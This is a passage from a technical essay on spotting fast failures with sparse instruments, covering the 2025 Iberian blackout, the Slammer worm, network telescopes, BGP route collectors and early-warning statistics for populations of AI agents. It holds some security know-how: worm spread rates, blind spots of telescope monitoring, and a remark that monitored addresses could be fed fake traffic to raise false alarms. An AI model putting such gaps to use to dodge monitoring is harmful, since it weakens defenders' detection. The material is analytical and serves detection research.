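| 12:03–12:08 | Oscillation at 0.63 Hz, mainly in Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19–12:22 | Oscillation at 0.21 Hz across continental Europe |
| 12:32:00 | No notable oscillations; voltage is below 420 kV but starts to rise |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 MW |
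| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, with 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects, and the system collapses |

A system that takes a reading every four seconds would take six or seven in the final 27 seconds, and the cascade from Badajoz to the loss of synchrony might fall entirely between two of them. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) shows that the panel could use PMU data from three countries' operators to map the voltage after each of the three disconnections.

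The panel also used the frequencies to help diagnose the oscillations. It recognized the slower one, at 0.21 Hz, as a familiar oscillation in which the eastern and western ends of the European grid swing against the centre. It traced the faster one, at 0.63 Hz, to power converters in a particular part of southern Spain. A system that sampled every four seconds would have shown these frequencies as 0.04 Hz and 0.12 Hz.

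Operators in Spain and France damped both oscillations by cutting exports and connecting more lines, but these measures also raised the voltage. Generators had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. When high voltage made some generators disconnect, they stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. An operator watching only for oscillations would have seen no sign of trouble 84 seconds before the collapse.

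Voltage variability had been growing for three and a half hours before the collapse. This could have been a sign that the grid was losing stability, or it could have reflected solar output, which climbs every spring morning. The panel described that morning's generation as typical. An analyst would need the same curve for many ordinary mornings before treating the rise as a warning.

A more useful quantity was the distance between the voltage and the level at which generators would disconnect. Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The panel also found that many generators were set to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules permitted. Sensors on the transmission grid don't record these settings, so operators would have had to collect them beforehand. Agents have similar hidden thresholds,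 such as the price at which a purchasing agent stops buying.

Even the synchronized data did not settle whether the voltage exceeded the Spanish limit before the first Badajoz disconnection. A PMU recorded 435.4 kV at the moment of that disconnection, just above the limit. The last SCADA readings before the Badajoz disconnections were between 429.9 and 434.0 kV, just below it. The panel warned that the PMU value might already include the effect of the disconnection because of how PMUs calculate and time-stamp phasors. A PMU computes each phasor from a short stretch of the wave, so if the time stamp marks the middle of that stretch, the value also reflects what happened just after the stamped time.

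The official reporting criteria did not capture the disturbances that preceded the collapse. The chapter of the panel's report reprinted in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) explains that the voltage in Spain was more than 10% too high for 16 seconds, but an overvoltage counts as an incident only after 30 seconds. The earlier oscillations met none of the criteria. Rules written for slower failures can therefore leave a fast one out of the statistics until it has become a blackout.

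### Eleven weeks to collect the data

The panel had a mandate under EU law to investigate, and the transmission operators supplied their data. The distribution companies and power plants in Spain were more reluctant, citing confidentiality obligations, according to ENTSO-E's *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025), a letter sent to the Spanish government a month after the blackout. ENTSO-E promised to keep the data strictly confidential and use them only for this investigation. It said the owners could submit them through Red Eléctrica, through the government's own inquiry, or directly.

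All parties had provided some data by 15 July 2025, 78 days after the Iberian blackout, according to ENTSO-E (2025). The panel then had to check whether the data were complete and good enough. Some Spanish data were still missing when the factual report appeared in October, and that report could not explain many of the disconnections. The final report came 326 days after the blackout. It took about three months longer than the final report on the 2003 blackout, despite far better instruments.

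Three other gaps had nothing to do with reluctance:

- **Rooftop solar.** Grid operators could not monitor most systems below 1 MW. Two inverter manufacturers had data that linked rising grid voltage to rooftop systems switching off, so a supplier could see a pattern across thousands of sites that no grid operator could.
- **Loss of power.** Red Eléctrica had still not published complete final data for the two days by June, because measuring equipment had failed along with the grid, according to S&P Global.
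- **Outside researchers.** Analysts at the US laboratory NREL had frequency data from across Europe but voltage data only from Portugal and Italy, and PMUs close to the affected area were offline.

Frequency is nearly the same everywhere in a connected grid, so outsiders can measure it from a distance. EPRI (2025), an American power research institute, reports a frequency step of about 0.05 Hz at 12:30 in data from FNET/GridEye, an independent sensor network run by the University of Tennessee. EPRI lists the start of a market interval, curtailment, and a disconnection as possible causes. Voltage is local, so it can't be measured from a distance in the same way, and the Iberian failure was mainly a failure of voltage control. The total load that AI agents place on a shared tool has the same weakness as frequency, since it doesn't identify the cause of a change and can miss local problems.

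ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) recommends more PMUs, with software that detects an oscillation, locates its source and triggers a response. It also recommends indicators of a weakened grid and of the risk of rapid voltage changes, and routine checks after every unexpected disconnection in normal operation. Those checks would expose faulty protection settings one at a time. The report also recommends that operators control voltage equipment automatically, because manual switching was too slow. At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's capacity in shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, was connected, and the rest could not be added by hand in time.

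The panel proposed a permanent data-sharing framework between transmission operators, distribution companies and power plants, so that investigators don't have to negotiate legal terms after each incident. It also recommended joint drills to make sure all of them can deliver standardized records within 24 hours of a major event. Under that deadline, the data ENTSO-E was still requesting at the end of May would have been due on 29 April. The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them.

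## The Internet: detecting fast worms and routing failures from outside

After the Iberian blackout, investigators had to ask power plants and distribution companies for their records. Internet researchers can learn a good deal without asking operators, because infected computers send packets to unrelated addresses and networks constantly announce their routes to neighbouring networks. Network telescopes record the packets, and route collectors record the announcements. Both cover tens of thousands of operators, but each records only a small sample of this activity.

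### Slammer, 25 January 2003

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, attacked computers running Microsoft's SQL Server database software that lacked a patch available since July 2002. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) described it as the fastest worm in history.

The whole Slammer worm fitted into one small packet. An infected computer sent this packet to one random address after another, and any vulnerable computer that received it started doing the same. Code Red, a worm from July 2001, had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply. Slammer needed no reply, so the main limit on its speed was the capacity of the infected computer's Internet connection. Early in the outbreak, each infected computer sent an average of about 4,000 packets a second.

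| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly before 05:30 UTC | The worm starts to spread |
| First minute | The number of infected computers doubles about every 8.5 seconds |
| After 2 minutes 40 seconds | The most accurate instrument temporarily stops recording |
| After about 3 minutes | Infected computers together send more than 55 million packets a second; full connections slow further growth |
| Within 10 minutes | More than 90% of vulnerable computers are infected |
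| Within an hour | Many sites block the worm's packets |

The growth rate can be estimated from the number of addresses, the number of vulnerable computers and the rate at which each infected computer sends packets. IPv4, the Internet's older and still common address system, has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, addresses. If 75,000 of them belong to vulnerable computers, about one random packet in 57,000 reaches one. At 4,000 packets a second, each infected computer infects another about every 14 seconds, and the infected population doubles about every 10 seconds. This is close to the published 8.5 seconds, and since 75,000 was a lower bound on the number of victims, a higher count would shorten the calculated time. Moore and colleagues also estimated that each computer infected seven others a minute, which would mean a doubling time of about 6 seconds, so the exact figure is uncertain.

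Indicators based on slow recovery could not have predicted this outbreak, because the vulnerable servers worked normally until the first packet arrived and there had been no small outbreaks whose recovery anyone could have timed. An analyst could have known beforehand how many servers were unpatched, which determines how fast such a worm can spread. Any other warning would have required detecting the outbreak while it was still small.

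Several instruments recorded the Slammer worm's spread. The University of Wisconsin logged every packet sent to an otherwise unused network and collected the best data on the early growth until the recording failed. DShield, a project that pools security logs from many sites, also captured the rise. Other monitors sampled packets or firewall logs on links that each served about 65,000 addresses. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003) reports that the monitors effectively covered one address in 16,384. They recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, but could not show exactly when each computer became infected or where the worm started.

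The blocking came too late to limit the worm's spread, but it relieved the congested networks. Blocking was also unusually easy because the worm used a port that few essential services needed. *Slammer Worm Dissection* points out that if the worm had attacked the system that translates website names into addresses, blocking its traffic might have done more damage than the worm did.

### How long an empty network waits for a packet

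A network telescope is a block of Internet addresses that no computer uses but that still receives packets. Nobody has a legitimate reason to send packets to these addresses, so almost everything that arrives comes from an attack, a scan or a mistake. A decoy tool that no AI agent has any reason to call would work in a similar way.

*Network Telescopes* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2004) calculates how long a network telescope takes to detect a computer that sends packets to random addresses. Let *p* be the share of all addresses that the telescope covers and *r* the number of packets the computer sends per second.

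1. One packet misses the telescope with probability 1 − *p*.
2. In *T* seconds the computer sends *rT* packets, and all of them miss with probability (1 − *p*)^(*rT*).
3. The telescope therefore receives at least one packet with probability *P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*rT*).
4. Solving for the time gives *T* = ln(1 − *P*) / (*r* ln(1 − *p*)).

For a 95% chance of detection and a small *p*, this is almost exactly 3/(*rp*). If a telescope covers 1/256 of the address space, the computer must send 765 packets, which takes about 77 seconds at 10 packets a second. The table gives the 95% detection time for other telescope sizes, and for a computer that sends packets as fast as the average Slammer victim.

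| Share of addresses covered | 10 packets a second | 4,000 packets a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 77 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 1/16,384 | 1.4 hours | 12 seconds |
| 1/65,536 | 5.5 hours | 49 seconds |
| 1/16,777,216 (256 addresses) | 58 days | 3.5 hours |

Speed partly helps the observer here because a faster sender is easier to detect. Suppose Slammer started on one computer and doubled every 8.5 seconds. After 30 seconds, about 12 computers would be infected, and monitors covering one address in 16,384 would have received about 30 packets. The worm would reach 1% of the 75,000 computers 51 seconds later. That might have been enough time for an automatic system to respond, but not for people.

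A fault in Slammer's random number generator made detection less certain than the formula implies, because the formula assumes that every packet has an independent and equal chance of arriving at the telescope. Each copy of the worm cycled through only part of the address space, and many copies would never have reached the monitored addresses.

A single packet may also be a mistake, so an analyst usually waits for several. Moore and colleagues give the example of an attack that floods a server with packets that carry forged, random sender addresses. The server replies to those addresses, and some replies reach the telescope. If the server sends 500 replies a second for one minute, a telescope that monitors 1/256 of all addresses has a 95% chance of receiving at least 100 of them. A telescope that monitors 1/65,536 has only a 37% chance of receiving any.

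### What never reaches a telescope

The method works only for packets sent at random. A worm that spreads through e-mail contacts or a list of known victims would not normally send packets to an empty network. The same is true of an agent that passes a faulty instruction only to its regular partners.

Some worms, such as Blaster in 2003, try addresses in order, so a telescope in one large block can receive a burst from an infected computer or nothing for a long time. *The Monitoring and Early Detection of Internet Worms* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2005) therefore recommends spreading the monitored addresses over as many parts of the Internet as possible.

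IPv6, the newer address system, has 2¹²⁸ addresses, too many for a worm to find victims by scanning at random, so a telescope would not receive the scanning traffic it relies on. Researchers can still collect stray packets by announcing routes to very large address blocks, which directs packets for unclaimed addresses in those blocks to the telescope. Karir et al. (2013) did this with five blocks that covered most of the IPv6 space allocated at the time. The collected packets can reveal configuration mistakes, but a fast worm on IPv6 would probably find its victims by some means other than random scanning.

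### Recognizing a worm by its growth

Even an empty network receives packets all the time, and their number can jump for harmless reasons. Zou and colleagues look for steady growth instead of a high count. Early in an outbreak, the number of worm packets per minute grows by a constant percentage, so its logarithm rises along a straight line:

ln *Zₜ* = *c* + α*t* + noise

Here *Zₜ* is the number of worm packets recorded in interval *t*, *c* is a constant and α is the growth rate. A misconfigured program might send ten times as many packets in one minute as in the minute before, but α would return to zero once the traffic levelled off.

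To estimate α, they use a Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of a quantity it cannot measure directly and corrects the estimate after each noisy measurement. The procedure has three steps:

1. **Wait for a surge.** Start the filter when the count exceeds twice its normal average in three consecutive intervals.
2. **Update the estimate.** Subtract the normal background, take the logarithm and correct α. Later counts receive more weight because random noise matters less as the counts grow.
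3. **Decide.** If α settles around a positive value, report a worm. If it settles around zero, treat the surge as noise.

They tested this on a simulation of Code Red with about 360,000 vulnerable computers, each of which sent about 358 packets a minute once infected. The monitors covered one address in 4,096 and reported once a minute. In the run they describe in detail, the filter started after 128 minutes. Its estimate had settled by minute 157, when the worm had infected 0.3% of the vulnerable computers. The other 99 runs gave similar results.

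If a warning comes when 0.3% of vulnerable computers are infected, Code Red, growing at the simulated rate of 3% a minute, would need about another 3 hours and 13 minutes to infect half of them. A worm that doubled every 8.5 seconds would need 71 seconds.

The measurement interval has to match this speed. Slammer could have grown 130-fold in the minute between two readings. Zou and colleagues therefore used intervals of one or a few seconds for Slammer, but they admit that the right interval is hard to choose before knowing how fast a worm spreads. Very short intervals contain few packets, which makes the estimate noisy.

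The growth rate also gives an early estimate of the number of vulnerable computers:

*N* = α × 2³² / η

where η is the number of packets that one infected computer sends per interval. With α = 0.03 and η = 358 a minute, *N* is about 360,000. A telescope cannot measure η well because it receives so few packets from each computer. The proposed system therefore adds monitors at the exits of ordinary networks, where they can count nearly everything an infected computer inside sends out.

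Counting the infected computers requires another correction. If the monitors cover 131,072 addresses, a computer infected with Code Red has only a 1.1% chance of sending a packet to one of them in any given minute. Suppose the monitors have identified 1,000 infected computers and 50 new ones appear in the next minute. Those 50 should be about 1.1% of the infected computers not yet identified, so there were about 4,600 of those, and about 5,600 in total. This correction assumes that all infected computers send packets at about the same rate. It becomes less accurate late in an outbreak, when many of the infected computers not yet identified are slow ones.

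All these tests were simulations with background noise extrapolated from one network's records, so they do not establish how often ordinary Internet traffic would cause a false alarm. Anyone who knew the monitored addresses could also deliberately trigger a false alarm by sending them a growing stream of packets.

### How route collectors work

The Internet consists of about 75,000 independently run networks. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to neighbouring networks which blocks of addresses they can reach and through which chain of networks. When a link fails, the affected networks announce new routes or withdraw old ones, and the change spreads from neighbour to neighbour.

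A route collector is a server that connects to other networks' routers and records the routes they announce, without carrying traffic. The routers that report to it are called its vantage points. Researchers began collecting routes this way in 1997, according to *Isolario* (2016). The two best-known public systems are RouteViews and the Routing Information Service (RIS) of the RIPE NCC, the organisation that allocates Internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia.

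Network operators volunteer the data. They originally did so because an operator with a fault wants to know how other networks reach its own. *Isolario* describes a collector that offers participants extra services in return for their routes.

RIS publishes its data in three forms:

- **Update files** contain every announcement. Petrie, in an older description of the service, gives an interval of five minutes between files.
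- **Table dumps** are complete snapshots of the known routes, published every eight hours.
- **RIS Live** streams announcements in close to real time. Amin, in *RIS Live BGP Message Stream*, introduced it as a prototype for monitoring and detecting routing events, and RIPE NCC's *RIS Live Manual* also offers researchers a continuous stream of the data.

Five minutes is short enough for studying most failures afterwards, but Slammer's growth peaked in less time. Even the live stream has a limit, because routers typically need a minute or two to settle on new routes after a change, and until they do, the collectors record intermediate routes that soon disappear.

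Slammer caused a routing failure that was visible in these data. By about 05:33 UTC, the infected computers were sending at full rate, and many sites lost their connections because the worm's traffic had filled them. Some routers and switches crashed. Moore and colleagues report that Tim Griffin of AT&T Research plotted the RouteViews records and found a substantial disturbance in routing. Most large backbone providers still seem to have remained stable. Within an hour, many sites were blocking the worm's packets.

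The route records showed that networks were losing and changing routes, but they could not have identified the cause on their own. The telescopes showed which packets were filling the links. The collectors also connect to volunteers over the Internet, so a congested link to a volunteer can look like a failure of the routes that the volunteer reports.

### A sample of 1%

In *The Next Generation of BGP Data Collection Platforms*, Alfroy, Holterbach and colleagues (2024) found that only 1.1% of networks host a vantage point for RIS or RouteViews. Among networks that carry traffic for customers, the share is 5.9%. Both systems keep adding volunteers, but the Internet is growing too, so the overall share has been flat for two decades.

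The sample is also skewed towards large, central networks. Small networks often connect directly to each other to exchange traffic. Each normally announces routes through this link to its own customers, but not to the larger networks that sell it Internet access. A vantage point in a large network therefore has no record of the link, however long it collects data.

Alfroy and colleagues estimated what this hides by simulating small versions of the Internet and placing vantage points at random. The table shows the median results for ten simulated networks. Peer links are the direct connections just described. In a forged-route attack, a network falsely claims to be directly connected to its victim.

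| | 1% of networks report | 50% report |
|---|---|---|
| Peer links observed | 16% | 90% |
| Failures on peer links located | 10% | 95% |
| Forged-route attacks missed | 24% | 4% |

A private data provider's roughly 1,000 routers had recorded 192,000 inter-network links missing from the public data, and the public data contained 401,000 links that the provider lacked.

Analysts often make the bias worse by using only part of the data. *Measuring Internet Routing from the Most Valuable Points* (2024), by the same team, simulated 600 networks and compared ways of choosing 20 vantage points. Points chosen at random revealed 12% of the peer links, while points optimized for finding those links revealed 56%. Choosing points far apart did worse than choosing at random. *Bias in Internet Measurement Platforms* (2023) also found that common ways of limiting the number of vantage points produced more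 bias than a simple random sample.

### Too much data and too little coverage

A single vantage point sends about 28,000 updates an hour, and the two public systems together collect billions a day. Many of these updates are redundant, since thousands of vantage points may report the same link failure. Of the updates collected in one hour in September 2023, 97% concerned a block of addresses that another update covered within 100 seconds. When Alfroy and colleagues also required matching changes in the route and in the labels that networks attach to it, 70% were still redundant.

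Before computing a branching ratio, the analyst has to group the updates that describe the same event. Updates about one failure arrive in a burst from many places, and a Hawkes model fitted to the ungrouped updates could count them as events that triggered one another.

The proposed remedy, a system called GILL, accepts data from as many networks as possible and discards most of the repetition on arrival. It works as follows:

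1. **Learn what belongs together.** Over two days, GILL records which updates about the same block of addresses tend to appear within 100 seconds of one another.
2. **Find a sufficient subset.** It selects updates from which it can reconstruct 94% of the full set. About 16% of the data is enough. Removing repetition between different blocks of addresses lowers this to about 7%.
3. **Build filters.** Each filter discards all updates about one block of addresses from one vantage point. GILL accepts anything that no filter covers, including data from new vantage points.
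4. **Keep some complete records.** GILL stores everything from a set of especially informative vantage points, 178 of them in the RIS and RouteViews data.

The broad filters removed 87% of later redundant updates. Filters that also had to match the exact route removed only 43%, because a new failure usually creates routes that the system has never recorded. GILL recalculates its filters every 16 days, since they gradually stop matching the traffic.

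For mapping the Internet and finding attacks, the tradeoff seems worthwhile. In one replication, selecting data with GILL's methods revealed 23% more forged-route attacks, with about a quarter as many false detections, from the same volume of data. But the filters decide by sender and address block, so they can discard an unusual update along with the routine ones. They also change how many updates each event leaves in the archive. Anyone tracking variance over months would need the complete records, because otherwise the effect of a new filter could look like a change in the Internet.

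Even with more vantage points, some routes stay hidden, because a router normally passes on only its preferred routes. *How bgproutes.io supports latest technologies such as RPKI ROV, ASPA, and BMP* (Holterbach, 2026) gives the example of a network that receives 3 million routes and exports 1.4 million. The rest include backup routes that would matter after a failure. The BGP Monitoring Protocol (BMP) lets an operator export every route it receives, including those its own filters reject. One South African network already shares the routes it receives from 465 neighbours.

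### Who runs the instruments in 2026

The RIPE NCC, a membership organisation, runs RIS and gives everyone access to its archives and live stream. But to limit storage and processing costs, it has become more selective about new volunteers. It removed the public application form and now looks for networks in countries where coverage is poorest.

The University of Strasbourg and its partners run bgproutes.io, a platform that grew out of the GILL research. The RIPE NCC's Community Projects Fund paid for the research, according to Davies (2024), and the platform now has sponsors. Operators can start contributing data by logging in through PeeringDB, a directory of networks, and filling in a form. By April 2026 about 100 networks had done so, 19 of them using BMP. With data from RIS, RouteViews and other collectors, the platform covers more than 5,000 vantage points. Researchers can query the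 data through a programming interface instead of downloading and searching more than a thousand compressed files.

Telescope data are harder to obtain, because the packets can reveal which computers are infected or under attack. CAIDA, an Internet research centre at the University of California San Diego, runs the best-known telescope and provides datasets to researchers. CAIDA's *The UCSD Network Telescope* reports that it covers one address in 256, though this figure may be out of date. An older CAIDA page lists the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Homeland Security as funders. Merit, a network operator in Michigan, shares data from its telescope, ORION, through Google's BigQuery database service. Both telescopes need large blocks of IPv4 addresses, which are now scarce and valuable enough that their owners may prefer to use or sell them.

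Even established instruments have gaps. In October 2025 six RIS collectors stopped producing table dumps in an incident that lasted nine days, according to IsDown's *Outage in RIPE NCC* (2025). In late May 2026 an infrastructure change affected archived RIS files, which the RIPE NCC had restored by 1 June. Pingoru's *RIPE Network Coordination Centre incident* (2026) records planned maintenance on 26 May 2026 that could interrupt the live stream for up to 30 minutes. A 30-minute gap would hardly affect a study of long-term trends, but an outbreak as fast as Slammer could begin and infect nearly all its victims in that time.

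## When agents and model versions change faster than statistics accumulate

An indicator signals instability when it moves outside its baseline, the range it stayed in while the system was stable. Climate researchers can use decades of ocean records as a baseline because seawater follows the same physics throughout. In the bearing market, the agents that set prices in March may be gone by May, so March prices may not be a valid baseline for May.

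Suppose the variance of the quotes has doubled since last month. The agents may be reacting more strongly to one another, so that prices recover half as fast. Several suppliers may have switched to a new model version that moves prices in bigger steps. Or the market's operator may have installed a less accurate price logger. Only the stronger reactions bring the market closer to a tipping point.

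In the linear model the variance is σ²/2α, so halving the recovery rate α has the same effect as doubling σ², the strength of the disturbances. A recording error as large as the fluctuations themselves also doubles the variance. If the lag-1 autocorrelation was 0.63 to begin with, it separates the three cases:

| What changed | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Prices recover half as fast | doubles | rises to 0.79 |
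| New agents move prices in bigger steps | doubles | stays at 0.63 |
| The logger adds random errors | doubles | falls to 0.32 |

*Spatial correlation increase in single-sensor satellite data reveals loss of Amazon rainforest resilience* (Blaschke, Nian and colleagues, 2023) applies similar reasoning to the Amazon. It compares three indicators, because a real change in the recovery rate should move all of them consistently.

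A version update can still pass that test. Suppose an update halfway through the window raises the average quote from 50 to 54 euros and changes nothing else. The jump raises the variance from 3 to 7 and the autocorrelation from 0.63 to (0.63 × 3 + 4)/7, or 0.84. Both would also rise if the market were slowing down. Subtracting a straight-line trend removes only three quarters of the added variance, which leaves a variance of 4 and an autocorrelation of 0.72.

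New agents may also simply act more slowly. In the two-supplier market, halving the speed of both agents halves the recovery rate, but the tipping point stays at *c* = 1 and the market is no closer to it.

### Instruments that change during the record

Chen and Tung objected to the Atlantic warnings because of a change in how the ocean was measured. The warnings relied on EN4, a database that divides the ocean into cells of one degree by one degree. Before 1950, only a few percent of the cells in the regions Chen and Tung examined had a measurement in a given month. EN4 fills each empty cell with the usual value for the season, so these cells show no departures from normal. As ships and floats reached more cells, real fluctuations replaced these fixed values.

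If the cells fluctuate independently, the variance of the regional average is proportional to the share of cells with measurements, so it rises tenfold as coverage grows from 5% to 50%. If all cells fluctuate together, the same growth in coverage raises the variance a hundredfold.

To test their explanation, Chen and Tung used salinity data from two climate models. The complete data showed no warning, but one appeared when they deleted the values wherever the real ocean had not been measured. Making the same deletions in EN4 did not remove its warning, which suggests that the filled-in values had contributed little to it.

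The same could happen if rival operators pooled their telemetry. Suppose 5 of 50 operators report in spring and 25 in autumn, and the operators fluctuate independently. If the pool substitutes a constant for each missing operator, the variance of the average rises fivefold. If the pool averages only the operators that report, the variance falls to a fifth of its spring value, because more of the fluctuations cancel out.

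Satellite records have a related problem because no single satellite lasts long enough, so researchers combine data from several. Smith, Zotta and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of resilience estimation based on multi-instrument time series*, point out that calibration usually preserves the trend, but that researchers pay less attention to preserving variance and autocorrelation. They found that mixing sensors of different accuracy can bias the apparent change in resilience, typically more for regional averages than for single locations.

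For example, suppose the true signal has a variance of 1 and an autocorrelation of 0.6, and each sensor adds independent errors with a variance of 1. The average of two sensors has a variance of 1.5 and an autocorrelation of 0.4. If one sensor fails, the variance rises to 2 and the autocorrelation drops to 0.3, even though the forest has not changed.

Blaschke and colleagues avoid joins between sensors by using one sensor at a time, which shortens their records. One record runs from July 2002 to September 2011, or 111 months, which is too short for two non-overlapping 60-month windows.

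Missing records also make indicators harder to compare. *The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators* (2025) shows that one missing value removes one data point from the variance calculation but two from the autocorrelation calculation, which uses pairs of neighbouring values. If a logger randomly loses 30% of 1,000 readings, about 700 values remain for the variance but only about 490 pairs for the autocorrelation. The two indicators are then calculated from different parts of the record and may disagree for that reason alone.

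### One update every 14 hours

Suppose 50 operators each update their agents once a month, at unrelated times. Some part of the population then changes every 14.4 hours on average. Detecting a halved recovery rate from the variance takes about 79 relaxation times, so the number of updates in a window depends on how fast the market recovers:

| Relaxation time | Window | Average number of updates in it | Windows without an update |
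|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 79 seconds | 0.002 | 99.8% |
| 1 minute | 79 minutes | 0.09 | 91% |
| 10 minutes | 13 hours | 0.9 | 40% |
| 1 hour | 79 hours | 5.5 | 0.4% |

When a population of agents acts fast, a measurement window fits easily between two updates, but comparing that window with the baseline is still a problem. If the agents' reactions strengthen over a month, about 50 updates separate the baseline from today's window, however short both windows are.

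Operators may also update at the same time. When a developer withdraws a model, every operator that relies on it has to switch by the same date. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that models stay at the top of its capability index for a median of about seven weeks. An operator who always wanted the leading model would therefore switch about seven times a year, and several operators might do so in the same week. Others keep a working version for as long as they can.

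Individual agents can be much shorter-lived than model versions, since an operator may start one for a single task and then shut it down. An analyst then has no long record of any one agent and can only track the model version or the whole population.

### Labels, segments and moving models

The easiest remedy is to label every record with the versions of the model, its instructions, its tools and the logger. Tracing standards can provide fields for this, but operators have to fill them in. Labels show when something changed, but not whether behaviour changed too. Splitting the data by version also leaves fewer records for each one.

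In *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems*, Lehnertz (2024) reviews methods for systems whose surroundings keep changing, such as the brain. He advises researchers to keep recording settings constant and to choose the analysis settings once. Otherwise, changes in the indicator may only reflect changes in the settings. When a logger has to be replaced, an operator could run the old and new ones side by side for a while to measure the difference, but would have to pay for both during that time.

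If updates are not labelled, an analyst can search for them in the data. Change-point detection compares the mean, variance or autocorrelation before and after a suspected change. A jump in the mean is often easy to find, but detecting a change in variance takes much more data. With 50 relaxation times on each side, a 50% jump in variance is about 1.4 times its standard error. With 200 on each side it is 2.8 times, which is reasonably convincing, but if the relaxation time is one hour, that requires more than eight days of data on each side of an update.

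Lehnertz also describes change-point detection as a way to find critical transitions themselves. But the method can't distinguish a sudden change caused by a supplier installing a new version from a critical transition in the market, so the analyst still needs a log of updates.

Once the updates are known, the analyst can cut the record into segments and subtract each segment's own mean. This removes the false rise caused by the jump from 50 to 54 euros. But a short segment's mean follows some of its fluctuations, so subtracting it also removes part of the variance, about 13% in a segment of 14 relaxation times and more in shorter ones. If operators began to update more often, the market would therefore seem to become more stable. Combining several segments restores the amount of data only if the recovery rate was the same in all of them, and whether it was is what the analyst is trying to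 find out.

Another approach fits one model to the whole record and lets its memory change over time. *Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series* (Sørbye, Myrvoll-Nilsen and Rue, 2026) does this by mixing two random processes and steadily shifting the weight from one to the other. Each process has a Hurst exponent, which describes its memory. An exponent of 0.5 means no memory, and the closer it is to 1, the longer the effects of a disturbance persist. The model estimates the exponents at the start and end together with any trend in the mean, and it works with irregularly spaced measurements.

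They tested it on 1,000 simulated records for each case. The table shows how often the estimated exponent was higher at the end than at the start.

| True Hurst exponent | 200 measurements | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 throughout | 51% | 51% | 53% |
| Rises from 0.6 to 0.7 | 73% | 85% | 92% |
| Rises from 0.6 to 0.8 | 89% | 98% | 100% |

With no real change, the method would be as likely to indicate a rise as a fall, so 73% is weak evidence. The method seems to use the data better than sliding windows do. In a separate test on 2,000 simulated records of each length, with exponents drawn at random, Kendall's τ computed from windows varied much more than the model's estimated probability of a rise. But the model assumes a gradual change, and updates are abrupt. Sørbye and colleagues note that the weights could follow another curve, which the analyst would have to choose.

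### Many short runs instead of one long record

An analyst with many independent copies of a population can measure the variance across them at one moment instead of over time in a single record. With *N* copies, the relative error is about √(2/*N*), the same as from a single record lasting *N* relaxation times. Two hundred copies therefore give the variance to within about 10% before anyone installs an update.

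Lehnertz warns that this assumes the copies are comparable and that the system stays stationary on the time scale studied. Regional markets that run the same agents might serve as copies, but permanent differences between regions would add to the measured variance, and a shared tool would make their fluctuations dependent. A closed test environment avoids both problems, and researchers have already run populations of language-model agents in such environments.

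Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, ran 221 separate populations. They adapted Music Lab, a well-known experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in parallel online markets. Each agent picked four of 48 newly generated songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Then the next agent took its turn. Each of 13 models supplied 17 populations, called worlds:

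- one independent world of 1,440 agents, who knew nothing of the others' choices
- eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents, who were shown each song's recommendations so far
- eight strong-influence worlds of 720 agents, who were also given the titles in order of popularity

In the independent world, which has no social influence, each song receives a share *q* of recommendations. In an influence world, its share is *p*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over all songs, measures how far the agents' recommendations differ from those made independently, and it is zero when the shares match. Averaged over the models, it was about nine times the human value under weak influence and four times under strong influence.

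The parallel worlds also showed how much depended on chance. In the independent condition, a song's share barely differed between two random halves of the population, but with influence it differed far more from world to world. For all 13 models, under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did. An analyst with data from only one world would have seen no sign that other songs could just as easily have become popular.

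Human cascades tended to correct themselves. In 15 of 16 human worlds, popularity matched independent appeal more closely in the second half than in the first. Among the agents, the change went in either direction and averaged close to zero under strong influence. The comparison is loose because people listened to recordings and downloaded songs, while agents read lyrics and recommended songs. Hashemi and colleagues call for a matched human experiment, and they don't rule out self-correction in longer runs.

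Under strong influence, GPT-5 strayed about as far as people did, while the small model Gemma 3 4B strayed more than eight times as far. Replacing one model with another could therefore change how strongly a population herds, even if the rules of the market stayed the same. This means an update can cause instability as well as complicate the statistics used to detect it.

The experiment supports using parallel runs to test how sensitive a deployed group of agents is to its early choices. It did not test whether parallel runs can warn of a tipping point, because the influence was fixed in each world instead of rising towards one. Every world also contained only one model, and the agents exchanged no messages. Eight worlds are enough to detect the large contrasts that Hashemi and colleagues found, but a variance computed across eight worlds has an error of about 53%.

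*Human Values Matter* comes closer to these indicators because it computes the lag-1 autocorrelation of a community's population. Residents, all run by GPT-4o, work in factories, pay for their survival each day, and can give to or attack one another. In these runs, communities started with 3 to 33 residents, half of whom were told to reject a particular value. The study also estimated the gap between the stable population size and the size below which the community collapses. The relaxation times in the table are calculated from the autocorrelations.

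| Value rejected by half the residents | Gap, in residents | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Relaxation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 | 23 days |
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 | 66 days |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 | 90 days |
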